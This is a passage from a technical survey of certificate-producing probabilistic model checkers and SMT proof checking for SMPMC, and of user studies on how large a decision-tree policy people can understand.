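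An extension of Storm that produces certificates certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, usually in less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states. The certificates also helped find bugs in the implementation. A proof in the proof assistant Isabelle shows that a valid certificate implies the bound, and the checker was generated from that proof. The steps that build the MDP from its description and read the files are still unverified. Optimistic value iteration, the algorithm in the SMPMC experiments, was left for future work.

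Kohlen and colleagues instead verified the algorithm itself. They proved in Isabelle that their program computes correct bounds on the probability of reaching a goal, even with floating-point rounding. Its speed is competitive with that of unverified tools. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates that cover several properties at once, such as a high chance of success and a low chance of an accident.

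Z3 is a difficult choice when the solver must produce proofs. *Sundance* (2026), which presents a solver for program verification, reports that Z3's proofs are coarse-grained and do not cover all of its theories. *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB* (2026) excludes Z3 from its main comparison after testing which tools produce suitable proofs, and keeps the SMT solver cvc5. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that rebuilds cvc5's proofs in the proof assistant Lean, though it supports only about 200 of the more than 662 proof rules.

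*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026) extends Z3 to write a certificate with every "unsatisfiable" answer. Each step of the certificate adds a clause and a justification, such as a chain of equalities or a combination of linear inequalities. If Z3 cannot justify a step, it records a hole, which always fails the check. The checker accepts only the kind of formulas that Verus, a program verifier, produces.

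None of this work covers SMPMC's combination of the two. A conflict from Storm fits none of the justifications in the extended Z3, so it would presumably become a hole in the proof. A complete certificate would need an MDP certificate for every conflict, a proof that each conflict concerns the right MDP, and a proof that the tree formula and the conflicts together are unsatisfiable.

This looks feasible for small models but could produce a lot of data. SMPMC's proof for the 54-state model 4x3-95 took roughly 576,000 iterations, and if each had produced a conflict, the certificates would contain about 31 million numbers. A simpler option is to save all the conflicts, recheck each with another model checker, and give them to cvc5 with the tree formula.

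### How large a tree people can follow

A machine can check a tree with thousands of leaves, one case at a time. This does not mean that a person can understand the tree, and there is much less evidence on whether people can.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 people predicted a policy's actions after seeing it as a tree, a program or one of two kinds of text. Participants as a whole predicted more actions correctly with the tree than with either text, but those with little experience of computer science did better with one of the texts. Participants in general also rated that text as more useful than the tree, so their ratings are not a reliable guide to which format helps them predict correctly.

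In a study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to lay users, several participants had trouble with a tree of only two features and two layers. One said it looked like a program. Another wanted the tree to show which branch applied to their own case, which is easy to add to any tree.

There is no established limit on how many nodes a tree can have and still be understood. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites five to nine items as the limit of human understanding and applies it to the length of an explanation. If length means the number of tests on one path, every tree with up to 15 nodes is within the limit, since its depth is at most seven. The trees of depth 19 that dtControl produced for consensus and csma are far beyond it. But one path explains only one decision, and to know the whole policy, a reader of a 15-node tree has to keep track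 of eight paths.

Researchers also tend to simplify trees before showing them to people. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), the best tree for predicting heart disease had 19 leaves and depth 5, but participants saw smaller trees of depth 4, so the study provides no evidence about how well people understand the larger tree.

The smallest tree is not always the easiest to learn from. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees for classifying mushrooms. The smaller one tests only whether a mushroom has an odour, which reveals little about how the model works. The larger one shows which features matter and how they combine.

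Policies pose a further difficulty, because a tree shows single actions while the value depends on long runs. Anyone can read the five-node tree for Rocks-6-4 and predict the agent's next move. But to see that the agent will visit every cell, the reader also has to know how the agent slips and work out where the slips lead.
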